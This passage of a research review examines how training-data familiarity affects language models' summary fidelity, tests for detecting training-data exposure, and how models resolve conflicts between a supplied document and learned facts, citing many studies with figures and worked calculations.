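The counts added only one or two percentage points on TriviaQA and CoQA. The large gain on NQ-Open is uncertain because the results varied widely between runs and the baseline tree did worse than a single threshold. The last column also includes the probability of the question's wording, so the gains can't be attributed to the counts alone. In one NQ-Open analysis, a tree that used counts worked partly by detecting replies in which the model had printed "Q:" instead of an answer.

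### Why closed-book results don't carry over to documents

On CoQA, where the model had a passage to read, the frequency of the question's wording in the training data had no measurable relation to whether the answer was correct. Answers that were common in the training data were more often correct, but this relation weakened under more lenient scoring.

The closed-book results of Kandpal and Mallen concern factuality, and they change when the model is given a passage. In Mallen's study, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retrieved Wikipedia passage beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions. On popular subjects, misleading passages sometimes made large models less accurate. Repeating a misleading passage lowers a model's accuracy but not its fidelity to the passage. Kandpal and colleagues found that a relevant passage reduced, but did not eliminate, the dependence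 of accuracy on training frequency.

Sadi and colleagues tested this more directly with 111 simple facts, such as national capitals. Pythia-1B, a small open model, answered only 27 correctly without a text to consult. When given a 31-line text that stated the fact, it answered 83 of the other 84 correctly. Like the models trained on anonymised text, it could use a passage without much prior knowledge of the subject. But finding one plainly stated fact is much easier than summarising a long report, so this test can't show whether familiarity helps with summarising.

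### Testing recall of a text

Name cloze is a test in which a researcher removes a character's name from a passage and asks the model to fill it in. The Orwell line becomes "Of course if ____ was home he'd put it right in a moment." The pronoun suggests a man, but nothing else in the sentence points to Tom. How much a correct answer proves depends on how easy the name is to guess. Suppose that a model which has memorised the line answers "Tom" 90% of the time, and that a model which has never seen it does so 3% of the time because Tom is a common name. A correct answer is then 0.90 ÷ 0.03 = 30 times as likely from the model that memorised the line. If the passage also mentioned Huckleberry Finn, the other model might guess "Tom" 60% of the time, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. (These percentages are invented.)

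A continuation test gives the model the start of a passage and compares what it writes next with the real text. A long exact match is strong evidence because hardly anyone could guess dozens of words in order. But models fail this test on most of what they were trained on. Janicki and colleagues looked for endings in which at least 20 of about 37 tokens matched in order. For five of their six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no passage from the 2020 scientific papers met this threshold.

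In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) used recall tests to study translations, which exact matching misses. They collected passages from 20 English novels and their published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published version of the books. They then asked GPT-4o to name the book and its author, or to fill in a missing character name.

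| GPT-4o's accuracy | English original | Published translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and author | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| Missing name | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o could usually identify books from new passages in languages such as Yoruba, even though a search of the training data for those passages should find nothing. Accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024.

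Much of this ability depended on character names. When the researchers hid the names, the models' average accuracy at identifying the book fell from 63.8% to 33.6% in English and from 36.5% to 6.7% in the new translations. A model can learn the names from reviews and plot summaries without seeing the novel, so identifying a title is better evidence of familiarity with a book than of overlap with its text. Filling in a missing name is more specific to the passage, but the models did this correctly for far fewer translated passages, and errors in the machine translations may have made it harder.

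### Token probabilities

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method computes the average probability that the model assigns to each token of the text, on the assumption that training made those tokens more probable. A variant called Min-K% looks only at the least probable tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ_{t∈E} log P_θ(xₜ | x₍<t₎),

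where E is the K% of tokens in text x with the lowest probabilities. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, whereas a text from the training data contains fewer.

Neither score separates whether a model has seen a text from how predictable the text is. A new contract full of standard clauses can look more familiar than an unusual poem that was in the training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Min-K% works less well on paraphrases. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, notes that later training on human feedback can erase the probability signals that these methods need. Most commercial providers also reveal little or nothing about token probabilities.

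*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's output. The model predicts selected tokens of a document twice, once with similar documents in the prompt and once without. Similar documents usually help with new text, but they can disrupt the recall of memorised text. In one example, adding them corrected 2 of a small model's predictions on a patent from its training data and worsened 11. On a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and worsened 1. The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse, which is 11 ÷ 13 = 0.85 for the old patent and 1 ÷ 11 = 0.09 for the new one.

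On 11 open models with known training data, this method separated seen from unseen collections of text with an average AUC of 0.952. The average-probability method scored 0.585, Min-K% 0.599 and a continuation test 0.732. The unseen collections were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in subject or style may have made the task easier. The signal mostly survived later training, which the survey reports is not the case for ordinary probability scores.

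The method did not work on five commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token only about 1% of the time. Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did continue the text, but texts they had probably seen scored much like texts from 2026. MMLU, a widely copied exam benchmark, scored no higher than the recent texts on any of the five. Lau and colleagues think strong models already predict such text so well that adding similar documents changes few of their predictions. If so, this kind of test becomes less sensitive as models improve.

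### How reliable are the detectors?

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters to test three methods that examine whole datasets. Only 201 of 335 results were correct.

One method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares a suspect dataset with one that the model has definitely not seen. It worked well when the two were otherwise alike. But on OLMo 2, an open model, it wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the model had been trained on the benchmarks MMLU and DROP. This probably happened because the training and test portions of those benchmarks differ in style or difficulty, and the method counted that difference as evidence of exposure.

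Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids the need for an unseen dataset by generating an artificial one. When its generator was trained on only 2,000 documents, the text it produced was easily distinguished from real text, and 12 of 32 results were correct. Training it on nearly the full collections raised that number to 23, but benchmarks are usually too small to provide that much text. The remaining method, CoDeC, resembles that of Lau and colleagues but uses token probabilities. In a test on small Pythia models, it classified every dataset as seen, so exactly half of its results were correct.

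The researchers also compared open models from commercial developers. LLM Dataset Inference flagged every family except Gemma 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the researchers concluded that Google had probably not trained Gemma 3 on those problems. This is weak evidence, because the same method missed known training on a medical exam dataset in all seven medical models they tested.

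Publication dates are more reliable, but they can only rule a text out, because a model can't have trained on something written after its release. An older text may or may not have been in the training data, and *Dated Data* showed that a declared cutoff is not a sharp boundary. A new page can also repeat old text that the model may have seen.

Janicki and colleagues compared name cloze, continuation and two other tests on models from 2023 and 2024. They assumed that the models had seen texts from 2020 but not texts from November 2024 onwards. Every test had an AUC of around 0.5, which is chance level. In name cloze on Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o filled in 80.3% of the missing names in both the old and new versions, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo filled in 51.6% in both. GPT-4o apparently got more names right by inferring them from the passage, since it did just as well on supposedly unseen text.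 Some of the new versions may have kept sentences from the old ones, which would hide a real difference. Hiding every name in a passage did reveal a gap on scientific papers, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 45.8% of the names in old papers and 36.2% in new ones.

Because each test misses some exposure and raises some false alarms, a careful experimenter combines several with evidence about where the texts came from. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, needed stories that six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had not memorised. They chose 20 short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and ran five tests on every story with every model:

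- Recognition: identify the work from its first 300 words.
- Name cloze: fill in a character's name in a 50-word passage.
- Continuation: write the exact words that follow a 60-word extract.
- Ending: predict the ending from the title and a synopsis of the setup.
- Title: say whether it knows the story from its title, author and place of publication.

The researchers kept a story only if no test on any model showed evidence that the model had seen the text. They checked every apparent success by hand and attributed each one to another cause, such as easily guessed names or scene headings repeated throughout a script. They replaced one story because any model could guess its names, but kept stories whose endings a model predicted correctly if those endings followed genre conventions.

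Passing all five tests doesn't prove that a model never saw a story. The stronger evidence for the scripts is that nobody had published them. The evidence for the short stories depends more on the tests, because some of the models came out as late as August 2026 and could have trained on magazines from earlier that year.

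## Are summaries of familiar subjects more faithful?

Summaries of familiar subjects are not consistently more faithful. In the study that addresses the question most directly, models made more errors when summarising news than when summarising legal bills or biomedical articles, although news was probably the most familiar subject. Some later studies found little difference between news and medicine, and others found news summaries more faithful. Comparing fields can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because news stories also differ from medical articles in length, style and much else. News about politicians who have changed office provides a cleaner test, since the kind of text stays the same while the model's knowledge goes out of date.

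### News, bills and medicine

Ramprasad and colleagues took 50 texts from each of the three fields and had two models summarise them. The models were GPT-3.5, which powered the early ChatGPT, and Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google. The table gives the averages. A sentence counts as faulty if the specialists marked it as unsupported.

| | News | Legal bills | Biomedical articles |
|---|---|---|---|
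| Sentences per source text | 26.4 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| Sentences per summary | 3.43 | 3.59 | 4.01 |
| Faulty sentences per summary | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Faulty share of all summary sentences | 13% | 11% | 4% |

The difference between news and bills could easily be due to chance. Each field had 100 summaries, two for each of 50 texts, so the averages correspond to about 44 faulty sentences for news and 38 for bills. The gap between news and biomedical articles, 44 against 16, is much harder to attribute to chance. Flan-T5-XL made more errors than GPT-3.5, but both models followed the same pattern across fields.

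The kinds of error also differed. Summaries of news contained more extrinsic errors, while errors in the specialised fields more often came from an apparent misunderstanding of the text. This would be expected if familiarity helps a model understand a document but also gives it outside material to add.

But an extrinsic error doesn't prove that the model had learned much about the subject. One news summary dated Loretta Lynch's nomination as US attorney general to November 2014, and an annotator objected that the article did not mention the year. The date is correct, so the model had probably learned it in training. The summary that named "Jeffrey Silberman" as a prizewinner also added a first name that the article lacked, but his name is Steve. A model that had learned more about Silberman would have been less likely to make this mistake. Familiarity could therefore increase true additions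 while reducing false ones.

### Was familiarity the cause?

To estimate how familiar each field was, Ramprasad and colleagues had the models write an overview from each text's title alone, and scored how much of the real text it reproduced:

ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest common sequence ÷ words in the real text.

The common sequence consists of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Recall was highest for news, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had been trained on more news.

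This measure favours short texts, however. Suppose 150 words of a model's overview match the real text in order. Recall is then 150 ÷ 500 = 0.30 for a 500-word news story, but 150 ÷ 1,500 = 0.10 for a 1,500-word medical article. The news stories in the study had a third as many sentences as the other texts. Unless the models wrote much longer overviews of bills and medical articles, length alone could explain the higher recall for news.

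The researchers also searched C4, a large collection of web text, for articles that contained the key terms of each title. News titles returned more articles than the titles of bills or medical papers. These counts are more direct evidence of familiarity for Flan-T5-XL, because Google trained its predecessor on C4, than for GPT-3.5, whose training data is secret.

Even if news was more familiar, the comparison covers only three fields, so any other difference between news and the other two could explain the result equally well. Ramprasad and colleagues therefore describe the role of familiarity as a hypothesis that future work would need to validate.

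One such difference is how much the summaries copy, since repeating the source's wording leaves little room to add anything. The researchers measured copying as the share of a summary's three-word sequences that also occur in the source. They found the most copying in summaries of biomedical articles, especially those by Flan-T5-XL. Within each field, summaries that copied more also tended to be more faithful, with rank correlations of 0.61 for news, 0.38 for bills and 0.16 for biomedical articles. The last figure may be low because those summaries had so few errors.

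The researchers suggest that models may also copy more of the source's wording when the field is unfamiliar. If so, unfamiliarity reduces errors by increasing copying, and comparing only summaries with equal amounts of copying would hide part of the effect of familiarity.

The link between copying and fidelity may not hold for every model. In *UniSumEval*, Lee and colleagues found that summaries with more new wording tended to be less faithful for two small older models (a correlation of −0.24) and four open language models (−0.14). For three commercial models, including GPT-3.5, the correlation was only 0.05. These figures combine nine fields, so they don't rule out a link within news.

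The choice of texts and annotators may also have affected the comparison. Ramprasad and colleagues used only texts shorter than 4,096 tokens, the most the models could handle. About 22,000 news articles met this limit but only about 200 biomedical ones, so the medical sample probably consisted of unusually short articles. The annotators also had to decide what a reader could easily infer from a text. A doctor may find more inferences obvious in a medical article than a linguist does in a news story, and would then mark fewer sentences. The researchers used a single prompt, and another might have given different results.

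### Do later comparisons agree?

*UniSumEval* and MSumBench, Min and colleagues' benchmark, allow a rough comparison with newer models. Both include CNN and Daily Mail news, biomedical articles from PubMed and government reports, with 25 documents per field. The table shows the percentage of sentences in English summaries with no fidelity errors, averaged over each group of models.

| Study and models | News | Biomedical articles | Bills or government reports |
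|---|---|---|---|
| Ramprasad and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL | 87% | 96% | 89% |
| *UniSumEval*, three commercial models | 97.2% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| *UniSumEval*, four open models | 91.7% | 90.6% | 98.3% |
| MSumBench, three commercial models | 89.4% | 83.6% | 86.8% |
| MSumBench, three open models | 92.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |

In *UniSumEval*, the commercial models were less faithful on news than on medicine, as in the older study, but by less than one percentage point. The open models were more faithful on news, by a similarly small margin. But *UniSumEval* contains only texts that were likely to cause errors, which may make the fields look more alike than they are.

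*MSumBench* reverses the older result. The commercial models it tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 6 points higher on news than on medicine, and the open models 12 points higher. The commercial models also did better on news when summarising Chinese translations of the same documents (87.7% against 83.0%). The labels are probably more accurate than those in *UniSumEval*, because the annotators saw arguments on both sides, but the annotators agreed less about medicine (0.46) than about news (0.67). With so few documents, the choice of model can also matter more than the field. On the same 25 news articles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.2% and GPT-4o 86.3%.

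Length may not explain why models did worse on MSumBench's medical articles, which averaged 2,360 words, than on its news stories, which averaged 504. In *UniSumEval*, models were about as faithful on long non-dialogue texts as on short ones (93.1% against 92.1%).

The length of the summary can matter more than the length of the source. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked models for summaries up to 30% as long as the document and used an entailment model to score each claim. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised Wikipedia texts of about 8,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Llama's scores also fell on scientific papers, biomedical articles and government reports. Scores for Mistral 7B and for summaries written by people showed no consistent decline.

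If a model writes longer summaries in one field than in another, their fidelity may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the subject. But length can't explain the conflicting results for medicine. In the study by Ramprasad and colleagues, the biomedical summaries were the longest and had the fewest errors. In MSumBench, the medical summaries were the shortest, averaging 60 words, and still had more errors than the news summaries.

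Lee and colleagues offer another explanation for differences between fields, concluding that fidelity depends more on whether a text is a dialogue than on its subject. Their averages give this little support. Across all nine models, ordinary texts scored only about 2 points higher than dialogues (92.8% against 90.7%), while scores among ordinary texts ranged from 89.9% for science fiction to 96.5% for government reports.

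In MSumBench, dialogues produced both the best and worst results. The commercial models scored 95.6% on conversations about travel bookings and 78.4% on meetings. A model is unlikely to know much about a particular customer's travel plans or a particular meeting, so familiarity probably explains little of this 17-point gap. The booking conversations were less than half as long as the meetings and consisted largely of plainly stated facts such as times and prices.

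A further experiment in *UniSumEval* shows that a general idea of what a booking contains is enough for models to add details, even when they can't know the particular case. Lee and colleagues took 25 booking conversations and replaced places, times, phone numbers and similar details with numbered labels, about eight per conversation. All six models they tested became slightly less faithful, by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to models filling in the missing details, either with something that was not in the conversation or with a detail from the wrong place.

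### When politicians change office

In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared summaries of news from before and after the models' training data ended. In one example, CNN reported in 2015 that Vice President Joe Biden would travel to Iowa, and PEGASUS, a summarisation model from Google, correctly called him vice president. It could have taken the title from the article or from its training. When CNN described President Joe Biden's efforts to speed up vaccination in 2021, PEGASUS again wrote "Vice President Joe Biden", a title that could only have come from its training.

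The second summary contradicts the article, so its error is intrinsic. Nothing would have led a model with no stored knowledge of Biden to make this error. So although familiarity should mainly lead to extrinsic errors, it can also make a model misreport something the document plainly states.

To find more such cases, the researchers used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to list political offices that had changed hands after 2019. They then collected BBC and CNN articles from two periods, 2010 to 2017 and 2020 to 2022, that mentioned both a politician and an office from the list. Four of the researchers annotated summaries of 600 articles, 150 for each outlet and period, and two of them checked each article. They used Wikipedia to classify unsupported information as factual, outdated or non-verifiable, much as Ramprasad and colleagues later did. The non-verifiable category also included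 ungrammatical summaries.

The study compared PEGASUS, which had first trained on a large body of general text (pretraining), with a model trained only on news articles and their summaries. Each model had a BBC version and a CNN version, trained on summaries in that outlet's style. The table shows how many of their summaries of later articles contained each kind of error.

| Error in summaries of later articles | PEGASUS | Model without pretraining |
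|---|---|---|
| BBC, outdated | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| BBC, non-verifiable | 24.1% | 67.6% |
| CNN, outdated | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| CNN, non-verifiable | 4.7% | 26.8% |

Pretraining made the summaries more faithful overall, mainly by reducing non-verifiable errors, but better grammar may account for much of the improvement.

Cheang and colleagues also conclude that pretraining encourages outdated errors, but their evidence is weak. The BBC percentages fit 43 and 36 out of 108 summaries, apparently the ones on which both annotators agreed. Chance could easily produce this difference of seven summaries. The CNN percentages fit 5 and 6 out of 127, a difference of one summary in the other direction.

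The difference between the two outlets is much larger. The researchers selected both sets of articles in the same way, yet PEGASUS made outdated errors in about 40% of its summaries of BBC articles and 4% of its summaries of CNN articles. They attribute this to the summaries each version was trained on. As Maynez and colleagues had found, the BBC's summaries often contain details that the article lacks, and models trained on them do the same. CNN's summaries stay closer to the article's wording.

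One BBC article from 2020 referred to "the prime minister" and elsewhere to Boris Johnson. PEGASUS wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron", a phrase common in the older BBC summaries it had been trained on. The other model, which had no pretraining, made outdated errors in a third of its BBC summaries, so a model can evidently learn outdated facts from those older summaries alone. The CNN results suggest that outdated knowledge causes few errors unless a model has also learned to add information. With older articles, a title added from memory would often have gone unnoticed because it was still correct.

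Cheang and colleagues tested two methods meant to make PEGASUS more faithful. CLIFF, which trains a model to distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, reduced outdated errors on the later BBC articles from 39.8% to 25.0%. But on CNN the rate rose from 3.9% to 6.3%, and the share of summaries with any unsupported information rose from 10.2% to 18.1%. ENT, which encourages a model to copy names from the article, did not reduce outdated errors for either outlet. The researchers suspect this is because the name-finding software doesn't recognise phrases such as "the prime minister".

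PEGASUS is small and old by present standards, and the researchers chose articles for which its knowledge was likely to be out of date. The percentages therefore don't show how often a current model makes such errors when it summarises ordinary news. The study covers only politicians, so it doesn't show whether models make similar errors about outdated scientific findings or laws.

### Overstated scientific findings

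A summary can also be unfaithful by stating a claim more broadly than the document does. Ramprasad and colleagues' annotators noticed summaries that turned specific information into misleading general statements. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts.

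One medical abstract reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose and duration and implied much broader benefits and safety than the abstract's conclusion did.

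Peters and Chin-Yee classified a text's conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- reported a result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

This definition is strict, since changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" is enough for a conclusion to count as generalised. The researchers accept that some general statements are justified, but they used the original text as the standard because someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what that text claims.

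Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 had generalised conclusions. When the researchers asked models to summarise the abstracts, 65 of GPT-4o's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's had such conclusions, but only 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies often increased the number. GPT-4o's count rose to 80 and DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24. In a separate test on 100 full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts.

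The study did not vary familiarity, but four of the models also summarised 100 abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The table shows how many texts out of 100 had generalised conclusions.

| | Medical abstracts | Other scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo summaries | 34 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo summaries | 50 | 91 |
| Llama 2 70B summaries | 51 | 83 |
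| Claude 2 summaries | 19 | 86 |

Nearly all of the increase occurred in medicine, but this doesn't show that the models treated medicine differently. Among the other abstracts, 88 already had generalised conclusions, which left only 12 where a model could introduce one.

Models may overstate findings because they prefer broad claims on familiar and unfamiliar subjects alike. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to make such claims because the people who rate their answers during training favour confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another possible reason, as language models in that study rated broad scientific statements higher than laypeople and experts did in every field tested. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such statements for reporting science, while the human participants clearly did not.

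Newer systems still overstate their sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied seven systems that search for documents and write reports about them. A language model compared each main conclusion with evidence from the cited documents and graded its overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. The researchers consider a grade of 3 or more materially misleading. On one set of questions, 27% of the conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6 received such a grade, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These reports combine many documents, so the figures aren't comparable with error rates for summaries of a single article.

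The average grade varied more between systems than between sets of questions. Across four sets, it ranged from 1.82 to 1.93 for GPT Sol 5.6 and from 2.20 to 2.42 for Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers did not sort the questions by familiarity, so this is only weak evidence that the subject matters less than the system. Summaries may also be unfaithful because systems don't always read what they cite. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited in its reports, and the researchers found that working with the full documents can reduce overstatement.

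## When a document contradicts what a model has learned, which does the model follow?

Recent models usually follow the document if it is their only source and nothing else prompts the answer they learned. They follow it less often when they have already given an answer, when the fact is well known, or when the document makes a claim that training has made them less likely to repeat. This evidence mostly concerns how familiarity does harm, because a model can only override a document with something it has learned. If the task is to report the document's contents, overriding it is an intrinsic error, like the outdated job titles in news summaries.

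### Swapped names and fluent passages

In early experiments, models tended to give the answer they had learned in training, even when the document gave a different one. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

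The researchers mainly tested T5, a Google model that they had trained to answer questions from passages. They used only questions that it answered correctly with the original passage, and computed

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers).

The ratio leaves out replies that matched neither answer, although such replies were common. The ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in the model's question-answering training.

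| Questions | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5% |
| New, but with an answer that appeared in training | 27.1% |
| New, with an answer that did not appear in training | 1.5% |
| From a different dataset, about news | 9.3% |

T5 had already been trained on a great deal of web text, so it may well have learned many of the answers in the third row too. Yet it almost never gave them in place of the substituted answer. The tendency that Longpre and colleagues found, to favor learned answers over the passage, therefore had more to do with training-data overlap than with general familiarity. It also reflected the quality of the training passages, which a search program supplied and which sometimes did not contain the answer. The less reliable the researchers made the search, the more the model later ignored the passages it was given.

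Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made the false passages too easy to recognise. In their example, a passage calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answers "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write new passages from scratch:

1. They asked a model a question without a document and recorded its answer.
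2. They chose a different answer of the same type, and ChatGPT wrote a passage supporting it.
3. They discarded any passage that did not clearly support its answer, and any question on which the model's own answer was unstable.
4. They showed the model the passage and asked it to choose between its own answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

On PopQA, the set of short factual questions that Mallen and colleagues also used, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was only 3.7%, so it followed the passage about 96% of the time. The ratio was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. The way the passage was constructed made a large difference, because the same models mostly kept to their own answers when the researchers swapped names instead.

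Some of the passages were true, however, so the 96% is not the rate at which ChatGPT accepted falsehoods. When a model's own answer was wrong, the new passage gave the right one. For example, a model that named Martin Ransohoff as producer of *The Cardinal* received a passage crediting Otto Preminger, who did produce it. ChatGPT's own answers were right on 44.6% of the questions and wrong on 44.4%, so before the filtering about half of the passages would have corrected a mistake.

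A larger replication supports the effect of fluent passages but shows that such percentages can change greatly with the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models a false sentence, such as one that makes London the capital of Poland, followed by a question about it. Replacing the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more probable in every model, by a median of 0.19. But irrelevant text sometimes had a similar effect. When the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8B went from following the sentence 29% of the time to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often had the opposite effect. Rewording the question alone changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points.

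### A test on 450 facts

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier results seemed to conflict because researchers were comparing three different situations. In the first, the model sees only a document. In the second, the document competes with an answer already in the conversation. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

The test used 450 PopQA questions, mostly about creative works, divided into three groups of 150 by the popularity of their subjects. The subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views ranged from 27 to 373 in the obscure group, 379 to 2,864 in the middle group, and 2,893 to 492,490 in the popular group. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one and turned it into a flat assertion. Five models then received the questions in four forms.

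| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| No document | The question |
| Document alone | The false statement, then the question |
| Reminder | "You said", the model's own answer, the false statement, then the question |
| Earlier answer | A conversation in which the model had already given its own answer, then "New source disagrees", the false statement and the question again |

A program searched each reply for the false answer and the model's own answer, then recorded whether the model had followed the document, kept its own answer or done neither. The table shows how often each model followed the document.

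| Model | Document alone | Reminder | Earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

A single sentence without supporting detail was enough to make most models give the false answer. This suggests that a document doesn't have to be persuasive for a model to follow it, so long as nothing in it reveals that it is false. The comparison with the earlier work is loose, because the models are newer and Jeripity Venkata did not test swapped passages against fluent ones.

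Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document about 14 percentage points less often when their own answer appeared earlier in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the structure of the conversation, but the prompt in this condition was also the only one to include a statement that a new source disagreed. That statement alone might have made the models more cautious. DeepSeek followed the document only 53.4% of the time in this condition, but it kept its own answer only about 21% of the time, and the remaining quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

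### Do popular facts resist more?

When the models were given only the document, the subject's popularity had little effect except on Llama. The other four models followed at least 94% of the false statements in every popularity group. After first giving their own answers, most models followed the document less often on popular subjects.

| Followed the document after an earlier answer | Obscure | Middle | Popular |
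|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

Jeripity Venkata also fitted a logistic regression to the individual replies, leaving out those that gave neither answer. It relates popularity to the odds of following the document, where p is the probability of following it and the odds are p ÷ (1 − p):

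log(odds) = a + β log(monthly views + 1).

The coefficient β was −0.391 for Claude and ranged from −0.376 for GPT-5.5 to −0.503 for Gemini. Its meaning depends on the base of the logarithm of views, which the paper does not state. If it is the natural logarithm, making a subject 100 times as popular multiplies Claude's odds by

100^(−0.391) ≈ 0.165,

or about one sixth. Suppose Claude follows the document on an obscure subject 95% of the time, so that the odds are 19 to 1. For a subject with 100 times the views, the odds are 19 × 0.165 ≈ 3.1 to 1, which is a probability of 76%. This is close to the drop in the table. With base-10 logarithms the odds would only fall by about half, to a probability of 90%, which does not fit Claude's 71.7% on popular subjects. The natural logarithm is therefore almost certainly right for these coefficients. (Another regression in the paper gives a pooled coefficient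 of −0.918, apparently in base 10. Dividing it by 2.303 to convert it gives −0.399, in line with the others.)

By the same calculation, a hundredfold increase in views cuts the odds to 18% of their former value for GPT-5.5 and to 10% for Gemini. The Gemini figure is unreliable because Gemini's rates barely differ between the groups, and the effect lost statistical significance when the analysis included replies that gave neither answer.

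Popularity may matter mainly because models are more likely to know popular facts. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 40%, so the false statement often contradicted an answer that was already wrong. In the reminder condition, Llama followed the false statement on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong without a document, but on only 56.6% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference, though three of them followed nearly every false statement in that condition. The regression did not control for whether the model's own answer was correct.

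Some false answers were also absurd. One named John Farrow, who died decades before the series began, as the director of *Breaking Bad*, and another named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model that has learned more about a subject can more easily detect such impossibilities, which could exaggerate the effect of popularity. Jeripity Venkata reran the analysis for Llama without the 60 items on which it had resisted the document alone. The effect of popularity fell by about half but remained significant.

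The scoring adds some noise. The program matched only words of at least six letters, so it could miss short surnames. It also couldn't distinguish a reply that accepted an answer from one that mentioned it to reject it. Nearly all the facts concern stable properties, such as a film's director or a book's author, so the results may not extend to science, law or current affairs.

Other studies find the popularity effect only in some conditions and models. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its own answer and one against it, it chose its own answer 65% of the time overall and about 80% of the time on the most popular questions. They call this a strong confirmation bias. But ChatGPT chose its own answer only 43% of the time, less often than the alternative. Passage order also strongly affected some models. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage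 supporting it came first and 83% when it came second.

Fouilhé and colleagues measured how common country names are in ordinary text. Of their 31 models, 17 answered from memory clearly more often when the country's name was common. The effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers suggest that models trained on very large amounts of text may store even rare facts so firmly that frequency no longer matters. Alternatively, word frequency in general text may be a poor guide to Qwen's training data.

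How changeable a fact is may matter more than how popular it is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed, and that changeability predicted this better than popularity did. If that holds generally, documents are least likely to change a model's answer on the questions where new documents are most useful.

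Jeripity Venkata looked for the same pattern in the PopQA results, using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the number of edits doesn't measure how often a fact changes. For example, an old film's director stays the same however often volunteers edit the film's entry.

### When should the document win?

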